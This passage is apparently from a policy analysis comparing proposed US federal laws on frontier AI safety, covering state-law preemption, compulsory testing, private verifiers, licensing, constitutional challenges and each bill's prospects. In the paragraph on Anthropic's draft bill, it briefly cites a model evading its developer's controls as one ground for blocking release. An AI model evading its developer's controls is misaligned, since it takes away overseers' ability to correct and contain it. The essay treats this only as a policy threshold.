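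Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption in July, but H.R. 9925 would still bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The preemption targeted laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute, still called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". By November, Trahan had given up on overriding stronger state laws.

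Obernolte also has a narrower bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding. The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). According to the Office of Congressman Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and build their successors.

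### Other proposals

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make testing compulsory. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department has secure laboratories and experience with nuclear weapons, but it would have to take on work that CAISI already does.

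A bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would set up an AI Risk Board and define frontier models by how well they perform, or could be modified to perform, dangerous tasks. This definition could cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but developers would find it harder to know before training whether the law applied.

In September senators were also discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

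Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Part of that criticism applies to the July FRONTIER bill, which sets almost the same thresholds and also limits officials' other powers.

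### Would compulsory testing cause delays?

A shortage of government testers would delay models if the law requires testing to finish before release, or let developers release them untested if the law sets a deadline instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem about a separate proposal for a compulsory CAISI evaluation. It also notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials had not settled which incidents companies must report. Given that delay, the 180 days that the July FRONTIER bill allows for each of three sets of rules seems optimistic.

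Trahan proposes using private verifiers, which the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) calls "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* counters that no private market for this work exists yet, so the government should do it first and hand it over gradually. That order seems safer. Letting developers choose and pay their own verifiers also creates the conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. The July bill would have the GAO report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry, but developers would still choose their verifiers.

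### Would large companies benefit?

Rules can protect established companies, because a large developer can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a new one. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that the bill ties coverage to heavy spending on AI and so spares smaller innovators. The bill's tiers support this, since a start-up that spent $12 billion on AI but had only $4 billion in revenue would not need a verifier. But that start-up's model might be as dangerous as those of its larger rivals, so the protection for new companies leaves a gap in safety.

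A licensing system such as MONITOR's is more likely to favour large companies, because a company earns nothing from a new model while it waits for approval, but an established developer can keep selling its old ones.

### Could officials misuse these powers?

Officials who can refuse a licence can punish a company they dislike, and the administration's treatment of Anthropic makes this a practical concern. The July FRONTIER bill has the fullest safeguards against such abuse, including written findings, expiry dates and court review. Congress would also receive every emergency order. State attorneys general could enforce much of the bill, so an administration could not protect a developer it favours simply by declining to enforce it.

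The regulator's position would be less secure. The July bill gives most of the power to make rules to an under secretary whom the commerce secretary appoints. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill creates this position in a line of its definitions. Such an official would find it hard to resist the secretary.

### Constitutional limits

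Developers could argue that requiring a licence to publish a model restricts speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech and that the export licensing rules for it were an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. The argument would be stronger for published weights than for a service that customers use over the internet.

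SAFE's resident evaluators may conflict with constitutional limits on searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotel guest records on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker first. Courts allow more intrusive inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining, so Congress would probably need to show that frontier AI is one of them or give developers a way to object. Jacobs's office promises "due process" but doesn't say whether that would cover inspections.

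Private verifiers are probably easier to defend. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy because the government agency made the final decisions. Similarly, verifiers under the July FRONTIER bill can refer a model to the secretary but cannot stop it themselves.

### Prospects

None of these bills is likely to pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when every unfinished bill lapses. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). H.R. 9925 was not one of the eleven, since LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee.

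Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in January, when Democrats are due to take control of Congress. Democratic control should help Trahan and Schiff get hearings, but President Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In June the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, which may let the administration argue that a law is unnecessary.

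SAFE is the only one of the three main bills with a Republican sponsor, but it would place the heaviest demands on companies, and one Republican's support is not enough to override a veto. MONITOR faces the same problem and has no Republican support. FRONTIER's chances depend largely on Obernolte, who is still talking to Trahan but has not joined her revised bill. He may not accept its treatment of state laws, since overriding them was one of his main aims. A narrow bill to put CAISI into law and fund it has the best chance, because a Republican-led committee has already approved one and companies such as OpenAI want a stronger centre. It would make the present arrangement more durable, but developers could still refuse a test.
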